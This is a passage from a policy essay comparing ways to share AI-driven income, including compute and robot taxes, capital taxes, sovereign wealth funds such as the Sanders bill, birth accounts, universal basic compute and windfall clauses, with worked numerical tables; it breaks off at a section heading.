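A compute tax falls on chips or data centres, the inputs that Growiec and colleagues expect to earn most of the income under full automation. Korinek and Lockwood oppose it for now, comparing it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, predicts that it would slow productivity growth, push investment abroad and do little for workers. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, favours letting companies build as much capacity as they like and redistributing the gains afterwards.

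American lawmakers have so far proposed small or indirect versions of these taxes. Senator Ron Wyden wants to end tax breaks for data centres and tax their operators' gross receipts, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. One of those breaks lets a company deduct the full cost of its equipment in the year it buys it. Representative Andrea Salinas proposes a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that larger data centres use. Electricity meters make this tax simple to collect, but Salinas expects it to raise only $1.76 billion a year. Paying every adult $12,000 a year from this tax would require a rate of about $18 per kilowatt-hour, roughly a hundred times what American households pay for electricity.

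Critics warn that data centres would move abroad, and Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation says this about Wyden's plan, which would not apply to data centres outside the United States. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that blocking data centres would send them overseas, but he also predicts that demand is strong enough for companies to build them without today's subsidies. If he is right about the subsidies, removing them would raise some money without reducing investment much. Much higher taxes would be more likely to push data centres abroad, because companies can run many AI services from almost anywhere.

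The AI Futures Project's Plan A would sell permits for chips and robots before anyone builds them. Growiec and colleagues treat the permits as equivalent to a capital tax that is harder to evade, because the owner pays in advance. The scheme still needs Plan A's US–China agreement.

A robot tax also requires a definition of a robot. Under a flat charge per machine, a warehouse could cut its tax to a fiftieth by replacing fifty wheeled robots with one automated conveyor system that does the same work. The charge would also be the same for a robot that replaces a packer and one that lifts heavy boxes so that the packer can keep working. Bill Gates has called for taxes on both tokens and robots, arguing that the tax system now pushes employers to replace people with machines.

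*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by Guerreiro and others that finds a temporary robot tax worthwhile as long as displaced workers cannot easily move to other industries. This condition fits the early part of partial automation, when there are still few robots and the tax would raise little. Under full automation the tax would raise a great deal, but it could no longer protect jobs.

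### Taxing all capital

Many economists who dislike AI taxes would rather tax capital more generally, or at least repair existing taxes. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers are choosing a tax before deciding what it is for. Leddy reports that they expect an AI-specific tax to do far less than its supporters hope, and point out that the United States already taxes capital more lightly than labour.

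One reason the public capture rate is not higher is that American law taxes gains on shares only when the owner sells them. ITEP, a left-leaning tax think tank, wants to tax these gains as they build up or when heirs receive the shares. Another reason, which Korinek and Lockwood note, is that a company that borrows to buy equipment can deduct the interest and also write off the equipment faster than it wears out. Together, these deductions can make the effective tax rate on the investment negative. Corporate tax receipts in the seven months to April were 23% lower than a year earlier, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). Fixing these rules would raise the public capture rate whether or not AI turned out to be transformative.

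The standard argument against going much further is that taxing capital hurts workers, because companies buy fewer machines and each worker then produces and earns less. Michel makes a version of this argument in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* (2026), writing that taxing the machine to help the worker "gets the economics backward". The argument is strong for tool AI and still good under partial automation, when machines raise the pay of people in the remaining jobs. It is much weaker under full automation, because wages no longer depend on how many machines people have to work with.

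Even if no capital leaves the country, taxing capital income lowers the return on capital and slows growth. In Korinek and Suh's model of full automation, capital earns 40% a year after depreciation, savers require 4%, and growth is half the difference, or 18%. The table roughly estimates what the tax could pay out to the public, as a percentage of GDP at the start, if no capital left.

| Tax on capital income | Annual growth | Paid out at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
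|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 20% | 68% | 230% |
| 50% | 8% | 40% | 86% | 186% |
| 75% | 3% | 60% | 81% | 108% |

The 50% tax pays people more than the 25% tax for about the first fifteen years and less after that, so people who have just lost their wages would have good reason to prefer the higher rate, while their grandchildren would have good reason to prefer the lower one. Even with the 50% tax, growth is more than three times the 2.5% that economists expect for 2030. Weinzierl argues more generally that discouraging some investment would be a minor concern amid abundance.

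Korinek and Lockwood argue that a consumption tax could redistribute as much as a capital tax without slowing growth, even in an economy with no labour. That is correct in theory, but their own conditions for taxing capital, a limit on consumption taxes and very unequal ownership, would probably hold in the world that developers forecast. They also show that the best capital tax rate is higher when governments cannot separate ordinary returns from rents, the extra profit a company earns because it controls something that others cannot copy. Taxing rents does not reduce investment, and a few dominant AI companies might earn large rents.

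Those profits may arrive too late to fund compensation on their own. Jackson and Kanik model an AI monopoly and find that its profit at first grows more slowly than displaced workers' losses, so compensating those workers would also require taxing people whose pay AI raises, such as the engineers who build it. Later, the profit alone is enough to restore displaced workers to their old standard of living. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when Fortune asked whether they supported the proposed AI taxes, although Amodei has said that a response to AI will involve "taxes on people like me".

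Capital flight is a stronger objection to high rates than lost growth. A country that taxed capital income at 50% could lose new data centres to one that taxed it at 15%, and the revenue in the table would disappear with them. Governments could limit the damage by coordinating their rates, by taxing sales where the customers are, or by taxing land, which nobody can move. A land tax alone would not raise enough if natural resources stayed below 5% of income. Countries with no large AI companies would have even less to tax.

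Weinzierl thinks conventional theory also leaves out the best reason to tax capital, which is to make people accept the economic system as legitimate. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits despite economists' advice. He expects them to do so more readily once the owners of AI have made large gains, and the benefit to social stability could outweigh the lost investment.

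In Korinek and Lockwood's most distant scenario, AI systems rather than people hold all the capital and reinvest nearly everything, so taxes on wages and consumption raise nothing. The government instead takes a fixed share of AI capital each year. In the simplest version, that share equals the rate at which people discount future consumption, about 4%. If people value extra growth less as they become richer, the share is about 11%, which would take over 60% of the yearly return when capital earns 20%.

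Weinzierl accepts this logic if people still control the tax system. If they don't, he asks why the AI would let anyone tax it.

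## Sovereign wealth funds, capital accounts and shares of compute

A government could make its citizens owners of AI too, instead of taxing the existing owners. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund that holds shares and other assets and pays out part of the returns. A capital account is an investment account in one person's name. The government or a donor puts money in, and the holder owns whatever it grows into. A share of compute would entitle its holder to part of the output of chips and data centres. Universal basic capital is the general term for giving everyone an ownership stake that pays returns, instead of a payment funded by taxes.

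### Why ownership suits full automation

In the ten-person economy from the section on basic income, nine workers earned $40,000 each and one owner received $240,000 from capital. If machines take over all the work and total income stays at $600,000, the owner receives all of it. If a public fund owns half the machines, it receives $300,000 and can pay each of the ten people $30,000. If income doubles, the payment doubles too, without a new law.

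A 50% tax on capital income, shared out equally, would give everyone the same amounts as shared ownership, but Growiec and colleagues still see an advantage in ownership. Under the tax, one person still owns all the machines and has a reason to hide the income, move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments. They call this prediction speculative, but company law gives it some support, because a company normally has to pay the same dividend on every share of the same class. However, a founder who controls a company can still have it pay no dividend, or sell its products cheaply to another company the founder owns. A public stake therefore needs at least the legal protections that ordinary minority shareholders have.

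Ownership also reduces inequality under tool AI and partial automation, where it supplements wages, but under full automation it has to replace them. Growiec and colleagues conclude that only two kinds of policy would then work: universal basic capital, and a basic income funded by capital taxes and linked to capital income.

Under full automation, chips and robots are the bottleneck, so a public fund that held shares only in companies that develop AI models could miss most of the income. Also owning chipmakers, data centres and robot factories would avoid this.

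### Filling a fund without oil

Alaska and Norway built their funds from oil that already belonged to the public. Alaska's constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties to go into its fund, which pays every resident a yearly dividend. Norway taxes oil profits at 78%, owns stakes in the fields, and puts the proceeds into foreign shares and bonds. Its fund holds about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian, and the government spends roughly 3% of it a year through the ordinary budget.

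AI companies belong to their shareholders, so a government that wants to copy Alaska's fund has to buy the shares, tax them away or persuade shareholders to donate them. OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. But according to the passage that Noema quotes, policymakers and AI companies would still have to work out how to "seed" it.

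OpenAI's chief executive had a more definite plan in 2021. Sam Altman proposed that companies above a certain valuation should pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares that they transfer to a public fund. After n years the fund would own

1 − 0.975^n

of each company, which is about 7% after 3 years, 22% after 10 and 40% after 20. It would need about 27 years to reach half. If Congress had passed the levy in 2021, the fund would now own about 12% of every large American company.

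Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026, would require companies with AI revenue above $200 million a year to immediately issue new shares to the Treasury until it held 50% of each company. The bill covers data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics as well as developers of large models, so it would reach the assets that earn most under full automation. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, and each existing share's claim on the company would be halved.

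The bill justifies this by calling AI a public resource whose value comes from the books, code, conversations and images people have produced over generations. That is a serious moral argument for sharing the gains, but it is weaker as a parallel with Alaska. American law doesn't treat published text as state property, and the people who wrote it live all over the world, while the payments would go only to Americans.

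Existing shareholders, including people with retirement savings, would bear the cost. Eight technology companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). If every existing share in those companies lost half its value, a fund tracking the index would lose about 20%. The actual loss would be smaller, because the bill makes companies separate their AI business first and takes shares only in that part. It would also fall mostly on the wealthy, since the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of all shares.

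The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, and like the token-tax bill it will lapse in early January. But in a Verasight poll of 1,690 American adults, 69% supported the share transfer, and 64% did when the question mentioned Sanders (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*).

### The voluntary alternative

Altman met Sanders in early June and told him that he too wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but could not support 50%, according to Fortune (2026). Sanders dismissed a voluntary offer of "5 per cent of our profits" as buying off the public, The Next Web (2026) reports. President Trump prefers voluntary stakes. Nolan (2026) estimates in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* that companies might donate stakes of 1% to 5%. By July, OpenAI had begun very preliminary talks about giving the government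 a stake, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and it hopes other AI companies will do the same. Anthropic was not taking part in such talks in June, according to Quartz (2026).

Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, backs a version without government ownership. He campaigned for Trump accounts, the children's investment accounts that Congress created and into which the Treasury pays $1,000 at birth, and he wants companies and philanthropists to add to them. TBPN Digest's *Brad Gerstner makes the case for Invest America* (2025) summarises his pitch as a capitalist alternative to basic income that brings people into the financial system before AI disrupts their jobs. On Fox Business' *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts*, Gerstner predicted more than $100 billion in additional private commitments within a year.

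Some of the money has been pledged. Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*, reports that Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, plans to give one share, then worth $165, to each of more than two million children. But $100 billion spread over America's 72 million children is about $1,400 each. The same sum would fund an annual basic income of $12,000 for adults for only eleven days.

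The table shows how much each route would raise the public capture rate, assuming the state also taxes company profits at the 14.5% effective rate used earlier.

| Route | Public stake after 3 years | Public stake after 10 years | Public capture rate after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public stake | 0 | 0 | 14.5% |
| Donated shares, at the top estimate | 5% | 5% | 19% |
| Altman's levy | 7% | 22% | 34% |
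| Sanders's bill | 50% | 50% | 57% |

Only the last two rows change the basic income calculation much. Altman's levy would take about ten years to reach a capture rate of one third, at which the earlier calculation gave a maximum basic income of about $16,100 per adult.

### How large the fund would have to be

Sen. Bernie Sanders values his proposed fund at $7 trillion. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, says a 5% annual payout would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of 342 million Americans. Alaska paid the same amount per person in 2025, after almost fifty years of oil money. A 5% donation from the same companies would pay each person about $100 a year. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a firm worth $3 trillion, which would be worth $60 billion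 and could pay each American about $9 a year.

A basic income of $12,000 for every adult costs $3.24 trillion a year. Funding it would take about $65 trillion at a 5% payout, more than nine times the size of the fund Sanders proposes, or $108 trillion at the 3% that Norway aims to spend. All the companies listed on American stock markets were worth about $62 trillion at the end of 2024. Prices have risen since, but the government would still have to own nearly the entire market to fund the payments at a 5% payout.

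This sum would be larger if the developers' forecasts came true, because the companies would be worth far more. The table shows what each adult would receive in a year at a 5% payout, assuming that American companies are worth $70 trillion today, that their value grows as fast as the economy, and that Altman's levy covers all of them from next year.

| Annual growth | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
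|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, the economists' median forecast for 2030 | $1,000 | $3,700 | $8,400 |
| 10%, in the scenario that Amodei described in 2025 | $1,300 | $7,500 | $35,000 |
| 18%, in Korinek and Suh's model of full automation | $1,600 | $15,200 | $141,000 |

Altman's levy would make everyone comfortable after twenty years of rapid growth. After three years, about when wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's fastest simulation, it would pay at most $1,600. His plan therefore fits the economy he forecasts but not the transition to it. Sanders's plan starts with half of each company it covers, and it would pay about $6,500 in the first year if it covered every listed company and not only AI companies.

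The fund would also need cash to make payouts. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders conceded that many AI companies are not yet profitable. To send the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, since private shareholders would receive the other half. The entire S&P 500 paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. A researcher quoted in Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* doubts that AI companies will pay "dividends in any normal sense" for a long time, and asks what a share in them would then mean.

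A fund whose companies pay no dividends can raise cash by selling a few shares each year. If its holdings grow by 10% a year and it sells 5% of them, it still grows. Norway's fund can do this because it owns small stakes in thousands of companies. Under the Sanders bill, the public could own half of an industry worth trillions and receive nothing for years. Even when dividends arrived, Congress would have to appropriate the money and could spend it on health care or housing instead of cheques. Alaska's dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 the next year, which suggests that this is a real risk to anyone who depends on the payment.

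### Accounts that start at birth

Personal accounts do not depend on a yearly vote, but they take a long time to grow. At a return of 7% a year, a $1,000 deposit becomes about $1,225 after 3 years and $3,380 after 18. A child born this month turns 18 in December 2044. If Shane Legg's or Demis Hassabis's forecast is right, the account would hold at most about $1,225 when AGI arrived. The child's parents, who would be the ones losing wages, could not spend it.

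Anthropic is more open than most supporters of capital accounts about their limits. In its framework, it calls the accounts "slow-compounding" and acknowledges that they do not cushion near-term job losses and cannot by themselves make up for permanent losses that come soon. It would extend the accounts from children to young adults and workers in exposed occupations.

Extending the accounts to adults would cover more people, but the balances would still be too small. To produce $12,000 a year at a 5% payout, an account needs $240,000. At a 7% annual return, reaching that balance takes a deposit today of about $196,000 if the account has 3 years to grow, or about $71,000 if it has 18. Making the three-year deposit for every American adult would cost about $53 trillion.

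The best argument for small accounts is that a 7% return may be far too low. At the 40% a year that capital earns in Korinek and Suh's model of full automation, $1,000 becomes $2,700 in 3 years and about $427,000 in 18. That rate is only an assumption, and competition for shares would push up their price long before anyone earned 40% on them. Even so, a small stake that people keep might be worth a great deal to someone who is now a baby, though it would not help a 45-year-old clerk pay rent in 2029.

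Anthropic also wants holders to be able to withdraw money for retraining, moving house and other costs of changing jobs. This is sensible if AI remains a tool, because the holder will soon have a wage again. Under full automation it would be a mistake, since somebody who spent the account on a course at 20 would have neither a job nor capital at 30. An account that replaces wages for life has to be nearly impossible to empty, so it should be separate from the account for job changes, which needs to be easy to empty.

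### What a share bought at market price is worth

A government could borrow money and buy AI shares on the stock market. If the price already reflects the chance of AGI, it would capture little of the gain. Suppose a share will be worth $900 if AGI arrives and $100 if it doesn't, and that investors ignore interest and risk. The price then depends on how likely they think AGI is.

| Probability that investors give AGI | Price of a share | $1,000 of shares if AGI arrives | $1,000 of shares if it does not |
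|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $180 | $5,000 | $556 |
| 50% | $500 | $1,800 | $200 |
| 90% | $820 | $1,098 | $122 |

If investors have estimated the probability of AGI correctly, the buyer gains nothing on average in any row, because the gain has already gone to those who owned the shares before investors began to take AGI seriously. A government that borrowed $7 trillion to buy at the middle price would lose $5.6 trillion if AGI did not arrive. If the public got the shares for nothing, the companies' owners would bear the losses instead of the Treasury, as Sanders's office correctly says, but a fall in the fund's value would still cut everyone's payment.

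According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), much of the growth of companies such as Microsoft and Amazon came after they had listed on the stock market, when anyone could buy shares. By the same account, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX created far more of their value while they were still private, which benefited a small group of investors. A fund that can buy only listed shares would therefore miss much of the growth in their value.

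Share prices do not show how likely investors think AGI is. The Congressional Research Service notes that US share valuations were historically high in August and that earlier investment manias ended in sharp falls. Investors have clearly priced in some success, though surely not Amodei's strongest forecast, so a developer who believes that forecast should think the shares are still cheap.

A stake in AI companies can be worth holding even at a fair price, because it pays most if wages collapse. Home insurance is similar, since most buyers lose money on it but buy it because it pays when the house burns down. Growiec and colleagues credit Korinek and Lockwood with this argument for spreading shares in AI companies widely before anyone knows how far the technology will go. A clerk who owned such shares would gain capital while losing wages. Clerks usually hold none, whereas engineers at AI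 companies usually already hold their employer's stock.

However, the insurance is expensive. To replace a $50,000 salary at a 5% payout, the clerk would need $1 million of shares after AGI arrived. At the middle price in the table, those shares cost $556,000 now. People whose jobs are at risk can't afford that. A government that bought the shares for them would lose $5.6 trillion of every $7 trillion it spent if AGI didn't arrive. Insurance on this scale is realistic only if today's owners contribute the shares.

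### Shares of compute and free access to AI

In 2024 Altman wondered whether the future might bring "universal basic compute" instead of a basic income, with everyone receiving a share of an advanced model's computing capacity to use, resell or donate. OpenAI's "Right to AI", described earlier, is more modest and covers access, not ownership. The main difference is that people could sell their compute but not their access.

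With tool AI, access is worth a lot to someone with a skill. A cheap subscription may let an accountant serve more clients and earn thousands of dollars more, because clients still need an accountant. Under full automation, clients wouldn't need one, because they could use their own free compute allowance to do their books. Anyone could also use their allowance to sell bookkeeping, so its price would fall to the cost of the compute that produces it. People would then earn no more by using their allowance than by renting it out.

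Some holders would still do better. A café owner with a good location, a landowner or a famous musician could combine the compute with something scarce and sell the result for more than it cost. People with nothing scarce to sell would have only the compute. If they couldn't sell it, they could get free medical advice, legal help and teaching, but they would have no way to pay a landlord. If a person's allowance is worth $100 a month on the market but only $20 to them, letting them sell it would make them up to $80 a month better off. This is the case for paying people in cash or in compute they can sell.

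The allowance would hold its value much better as a fixed fraction of all computing capacity than as a fixed number of tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given result falls about 13-fold a year, so a fixed number of tokens worth $1,000 today would be worth about $77 next year and $6 the year after. A fixed fraction would provide more compute as chips improve and capacity grows. Under full automation, computing capacity would be the bottleneck, and the owner of a fixed fraction would be in much the same position as a shareholder in data centres.

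An equal share of today's computing capacity would be tiny. On Restrepo's lower estimate of the brain's capacity, one person's share would do about 1/80,000 of the work of one brain. AI companies and others will invest close to $600 billion in the United States this year, or about $2,200 of equipment per adult. If that equipment earned 10% a year after wear and obsolescence, each adult would receive $220 a year.

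Growiec and colleagues write that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate holdings of universal basic capital, because its effect on inequality would otherwise collapse. For example, a parent who is behind on the rent might sell a lifetime claim to $12,000 a year for a few thousand dollars, and within a few years a small number of buyers could own most of the claims. Similarly, after Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many people sold theirs cheaply and a few buyers built up large holdings.

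Under this rule, the law could still let holders sell each month's compute capacity while forbidding them to sell the right to next year's. American law already protects Social Security pensions similarly: pensioners can spend each payment but can't sign away future ones. However, holders couldn't sell their stake to start a business. The AI Futures Project's Plan A avoids the question of whether to allow such sales by keeping the machines privately owned and paying citizens from the sale of permits, but the payments then depend on the government continuing to charge for permits.

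### Investment and political control

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the Sanders bill "straight up confiscation of property", The Next Web reports. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge it in court as unconstitutional. A single levy on existing wealth does little harm to future investment if investors believe it will never be repeated. The Sanders bill gives them reason to doubt this, because a company would owe the Treasury more shares each time it issued new ones, including those it gives to staff.

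Suppose a company half owned by the Treasury sells $100 million of new shares to build a data centre. It must also give the Treasury $100 million of shares to keep the Treasury's stake at half. The existing private owners pay for that gift and receive only half of what the data centre adds to the company's value, so they gain only if it adds more than $200 million. If the company borrowed the money instead, they would gain if the data centre added more than $100 million. The rule would therefore push an industry that already spends enormous sums on construction to rely more on debt, which makes any crash worse. Congress could exempt shares that a company sells for cash. The public's stake would then gradually shrink, but the company would have more money to grow.

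Altman's levy works more like a permanent tax. With tool AI, a yearly transfer of 2.5% would take more than a third of a 7% return and discourage a good deal of investment. If capital earned 40%, the transfer would take about a sixteenth of the return. Companies might move abroad to escape either plan. The Sanders bill has rules against this. Mark Garman, an emeritus academic at Berkeley whose work Growiec and colleagues review, would base each company's contribution on its sales inside the country, so moving its headquarters would not reduce the contribution.

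Political control worries the bill's opponents at least as much. A seven-member commission, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allow. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment, even against the company's financial interests, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, predicts that presidents would use the seats for their own agendas and that companies would use them to win contracts and keep out competitors. It also points out that the same owner would be represented on the boards of rival companies. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate those companies, but its directors would all pursue the same goals.

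The bill contains safeguards against some of this. No more than four commissioners may belong to one party, none may own shares in an AI company, the president can remove them only for misconduct or neglect, and the commission must publish its votes every quarter. Sanders sees public control as the main point of the bill, because it would let people refuse developments that harm them. He told reporters that board members could try to stop decisions that cause widespread job losses.

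That purpose conflicts with the dividend. If the directors stop a company from automating, its profits and the payments fall. This may be worthwhile under partial automation, when the jobs still produce something people need. Under full automation, the company would preserve work that machines could do by giving up income that everyone depends on. A government would have to choose whether the fund exists to slow automation or to share its proceeds, and the answer should change as AI becomes more capable. A passive fund with no votes would avoid this conflict and most of the political interference, but would leave founders free to pay themselves first.

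Voluntary stakes have a different weakness. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* calls company-by-company deals "another form of corruption", because a firm that gives the government shares can expect something in return. The Council on Foreign Relations discussion *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises the possibility that Altman's offer is meant to win government contracts or friends in the administration. Neither source proves such a bargain, but a law that treats every company alike leaves less room for one than a negotiation between a president and a chief executive.

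### The state as owner and regulator

Axios points out that if the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in any decision about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. This objection applies to every public stake, however the government obtained it, and it becomes more serious as developers' systems become more dangerous.

The size of the conflict depends on how much people rely on the payments. If the public owns half of a company worth $3 trillion and a safety order cuts the company's value by 10%, the fund loses $150 billion and the yearly payment falls by about $22 per person, which few voters would notice. Now suppose that wages have disappeared, the fund pays every adult $12,000 a year, and a pause across the industry cuts the fund's value by 10%. Each adult loses $1,200 a year, a tenth of what they live on. A regulator who wanted to stop a dangerous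 model would then be asking nearly the whole electorate to accept that loss.

Defenders can reply that the state already has a stake because it taxes company profits, and that a basic income funded by capital taxes would expose people to the same loss. Both points are correct, so the conflict comes from living on AI income, whether through taxes or ownership. Owning shares also brings votes, board seats and an official whose job is to make the holdings grow.

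Norway reduces the conflict by investing its fund only abroad, so the fund doesn't own the companies the government regulates. The United States could not do this without excluding the most important AI companies from its fund. It could instead hold a small stake in every large company, as Altman's levy would, and keep the fund's managers apart from the agency that approves AI models. Such a fund would lose less from a delay to any one model than a fund that owned half of a few AI developers, so its managers would have less reason to object to the delay.

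## Windfall clauses and the profits they depend on

A windfall clause is a company's advance promise to give away a set part of any profits above an extremely high threshold. A company can adopt one by signing it, whereas taxes and compulsory public stakes need a law. The EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* page credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked it out in detail in *The Windfall Clause*, written at Oxford with some funding from OpenAI. They wrote it for a case they considered unlikely, in which one company or a handful earn more from AI than any company has ever earned.

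### What a company would owe

The threshold is a share of world output, because a profit that is enormous today could be ordinary in a much larger economy. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 1%, applied to a company's yearly pre-tax profit. Their sample schedule works like income tax bands. The dollar amounts below assume world output of roughly $120 trillion a year.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | In dollars today | Part of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
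|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

The 1% band is there for practice. A company that had already made small payments would find it harder to argue later that it never took the promise seriously, and the fund receiving the money would learn to spend it while the sums were small.

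A company that earned $2.4 trillion in a year, or 2% of world output, would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion and $240 billion on the rest. The total is about $251 billion, a little over 10% of its profit. That is $930 for each American adult, or about $30 for each person in the world. To pay for the standard American basic income of $12,000 per adult, a single company would have to earn $14.1 trillion, or 43% of American GDP.

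No AI company is close to these sums. In 2018, the year O'Keefe and colleagues used for comparison, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned more than 0.1% of world output, and Apple earned about 0.06%. Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, has since reached the first threshold. It earned roughly $140 billion before tax in its financial year to January 2026, so it would owe 1% of the $20 billion above the threshold, or $200 million. If its profits doubled, it would owe $1.6 billion. Anthropic would owe nothing, because it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

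### Why a board might sign

Most large American companies are registered in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interest. Courts there rarely second-guess directors' judgment of that interest, and they allow gifts to charity because goodwill benefits the company. The gifts must be reasonable, though, and judges use the limit on tax deductions for corporate charity, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A windfall payment could go well beyond that.

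O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the board signs it. Stock options work the same way. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later earned him $5.3 billion. That sum would have been excessive pay at a company valued at $100 million earlier that year, but the options were legal because nobody knew what they would be worth when they were granted.

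The expected cost of a windfall clause also looked small. In their example, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year forever. At a 10% annual discount rate, the expected cost today is $649 million. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $447 million that year. A company that agreed to the clause would get a better reputation with its staff, customers and governments long before it had to pay anything.

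This case gets weaker as AI companies grow more confident. If the same payments had a 10% chance of starting in 2036, the promise would cost about $170 billion today. A company that tells its investors that AGI is a few years away can hardly tell a judge that a windfall is a remote possibility. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign once they expected the profits. However, OpenAI and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, which must consider people other than their shareholders, so their boards probably have more freedom than Delaware law gives the board of an ordinary company.

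The obvious alternative is to tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes have more democratic legitimacy and that companies might be more likely to pay them, and they would let a fair, well-designed tax replace the clause. They argue for the clause on practical grounds, because it needs approval from a few corporate boards rather than a majority in Congress, and the money can go to people in any country.

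### Making the company pay

Making a promise to a charity legally binding is easier than collecting the money. American courts usually enforce such a promise even if the charity gives nothing in return. In California and New York, somebody must also have acted on the promise, but setting up a fund to receive the money would meet that condition.

To avoid paying, a signatory could move its profits to a subsidiary, so the clause would have to count the whole group's profits. It could try to pay everything out as dividends first, but this would be illegal while it owed money under a binding clause. It could also sell its AI to a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing by selling for less than the AI is worth.

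That reply doesn't account for the timing of the payments. If the buyer pays $5 trillion and the seller books it all in one year, the seller owes about $771 billion under the sample schedule. If the seller instead takes the money as licence fees of $1 trillion a year for five years, it never reaches the 20% band and owes $44 billion in total. A clause could prevent this by adding up profits over several years. It would be much harder to stop a company from spending its income on research, salaries and computing, which lowers its profit and may be what it wants to do anyway.

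A company could also break the promise. English courts, for example, award compensation only for losses that both sides could have expected when they signed, and a judge who thought a windfall far-fetched might award very little. A board can safely sign the clause because a windfall is unlikely, but for the same reason, breaking it before the profits arrive would cost the company little. Even after they arrive, a company that owed $251 billion and put its chance of losing in court at 30% would expect to save about $175 billion by refusing to pay, not counting legal fees and damage to its reputation.

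To make refusal harder, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company pay the fund's legal costs and share any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. Their best suggestion is to give the fund shares in the company instead of a claim to cash. Courts are more willing to order someone to hand over shares that nobody can buy elsewhere than to enforce an unusual debt. A fund that already holds the shares also doesn't need to sue for them.

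### Whether a clause makes a race safer

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether sharing the prize would also make companies more careful. In their model, companies race to build transformative AI, and each decides how much safety work to do. Safety work slows a company down. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster that ruins everyone. If the companies know each other's abilities, the leader chooses

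safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

Δ (delta) is the leader's advantage in ability over the second company. The letter e stands for "enmity", which measures how much a company minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If the winner has promised to give away a share τ (tau) of the prize, e shrinks to

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × w)

Here w measures how much companies dislike the donation, on the same scale as e. Losing matters less when the winner keeps less, so companies take fewer risks to win. The table uses an advantage of 0.1, an enmity of 0.5 and a w of 0.2.

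| Share of the prize given away | Chance of avoiding disaster | Value of the race to the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 22% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 36% | 0.32 |
| 83% | 100% | 0.83 |

The winner does best by giving away 83% of the prize, because a prize that comes with an 80% chance of disaster isn't worth much. Bova and colleagues find that companies generally gain more from a clause when the race is more dangerous. But a company with 2% of world output would give away only about 10% under the sample schedule, which would hardly change its behaviour. To make the race safe, a clause would have to be much more generous than the one O'Keefe and colleagues sketched.

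The model also assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs it, and that the winner keeps its word. Because both the United States and China have serious developers, getting every signature would amount to a treaty. On the second assumption, Bova and colleagues find that a leader usually prefers the clause to having none, but would like to weaken it once it knows it is ahead. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can be fully safe without the clause. That company gains nothing from the clause and is also the most likely to earn a windfall.

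### OpenAI's cap on returns

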